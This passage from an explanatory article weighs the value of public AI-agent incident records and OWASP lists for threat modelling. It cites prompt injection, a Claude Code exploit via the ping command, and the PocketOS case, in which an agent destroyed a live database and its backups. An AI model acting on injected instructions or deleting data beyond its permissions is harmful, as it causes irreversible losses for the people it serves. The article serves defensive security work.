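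The project's leaders also say that the incident data supports their main advice, which is to assume that the model will be fooled and build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. There are good reasons for this advice, but counting failures doesn't show that it works. Researchers would need to compare losses at similar companies that do and don't follow it.

### Arguments about learning from past incidents

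Incident records contain only failures that someone noticed and made public, so a team that starts from them may prepare for known attacks and overlook new ones. Expert judgement only partly corrects this, because experts read the same publications. A team can reduce the problem by looking for threats in its own design before consulting the records.

New reporting laws may make the record more lopsided. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn a national response team within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. But Constantin notes that the Act covers products, not how companies deploy agents. If these reports become public, data on exploited flaws will improve, but data on agents with excessive permissions may not.

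Hindsight can also make a failure look more obvious than it was. Before the Claude Code exploit, ping was one of many commands that looked harmless, but someone who reads about the exploit may think Anthropic should obviously have required approval for it. That reader may also learn too narrow a lesson and block ping while leaving a similar command available. The threat-modelling procedure guards against this by turning each record into general conditions. A team can also check how obvious a failure was by showing colleagues the original design, without the outcome, and asking what could go wrong.

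Agents also change faster than catalogues. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that when OWASP created its list, most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and permissions had become normal. An old record of a chatbot's mistake may be little help in predicting what a new agent would do with access to a bank account.

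Expert judgement goes out of date too. Wilson said that prompt injection at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, a flaw that careful developers could largely avoid, and that this assumption proved false. Some lessons last because they concern access rather than the behaviour of a particular model. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins, points out that a fooled agent does far less damage if it can reach only one record instead of a whole database.

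Revising a list to keep up with events can also make older records harder to compare with newer ones. Respan notes that the code LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption in 2026. Anyone who charts incidents by code without converting the older records could mistake the renumbering for a change in the incidents.

The main argument for using incidents is that they can draw attention to something a team has neglected. For example, the Agent Incident Registry includes failures that involved no attacker, which give a company that has tested only for attacks a reason to test for accidents. The company could overcorrect if it then divides its testing in proportion to the records. It can avoid this by using the records only to add threats to its list, not to rank or remove them.

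Incidents also make a threat concrete. The term "excessive agency" is too general to show a developer what to check, but one who has read about the PocketOS case might think to check whether an agent in a test environment can delete the live database and its backups. A few well-documented cases are more useful for this purpose than hundreds of short entries.

Records can also help a security team get money and staff. A manager who ignores a general warning may pay for better backups after reading that a similar company lost its data. OWASP's lists have no legal force, but Respan says auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in the first 48 hours.

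This influence also gives vendors a reason to promote whichever incidents suit their products, and a dramatic case can attract money that would do more good elsewhere. A manager can ask whoever proposes a control to show that the conditions that led to the incident exist in the company's system, and to compare the control's cost with the possible loss. For instance, the manager should reject a proposal to protect an agent's memory if the company's agent has no memory.

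Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the emphasis on controls. An agent behaves differently each time it runs, so he thinks nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. In his view, it would be better to detect failures quickly, find their causes and let the system adapt. His argument supports learning from incidents, but mainly from a company's own, because the company can see the logs and permissions that public records leave out.

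Learning from incidents works best for mistakes that a company can reverse. The PocketOS deletion happened too quickly for anyone to learn from the first sign of trouble. A company can use experience to decide how its agent words a routine reply, but it needs to restrict irreversible actions before the first failure, whether or not a catalogue contains a similar case.
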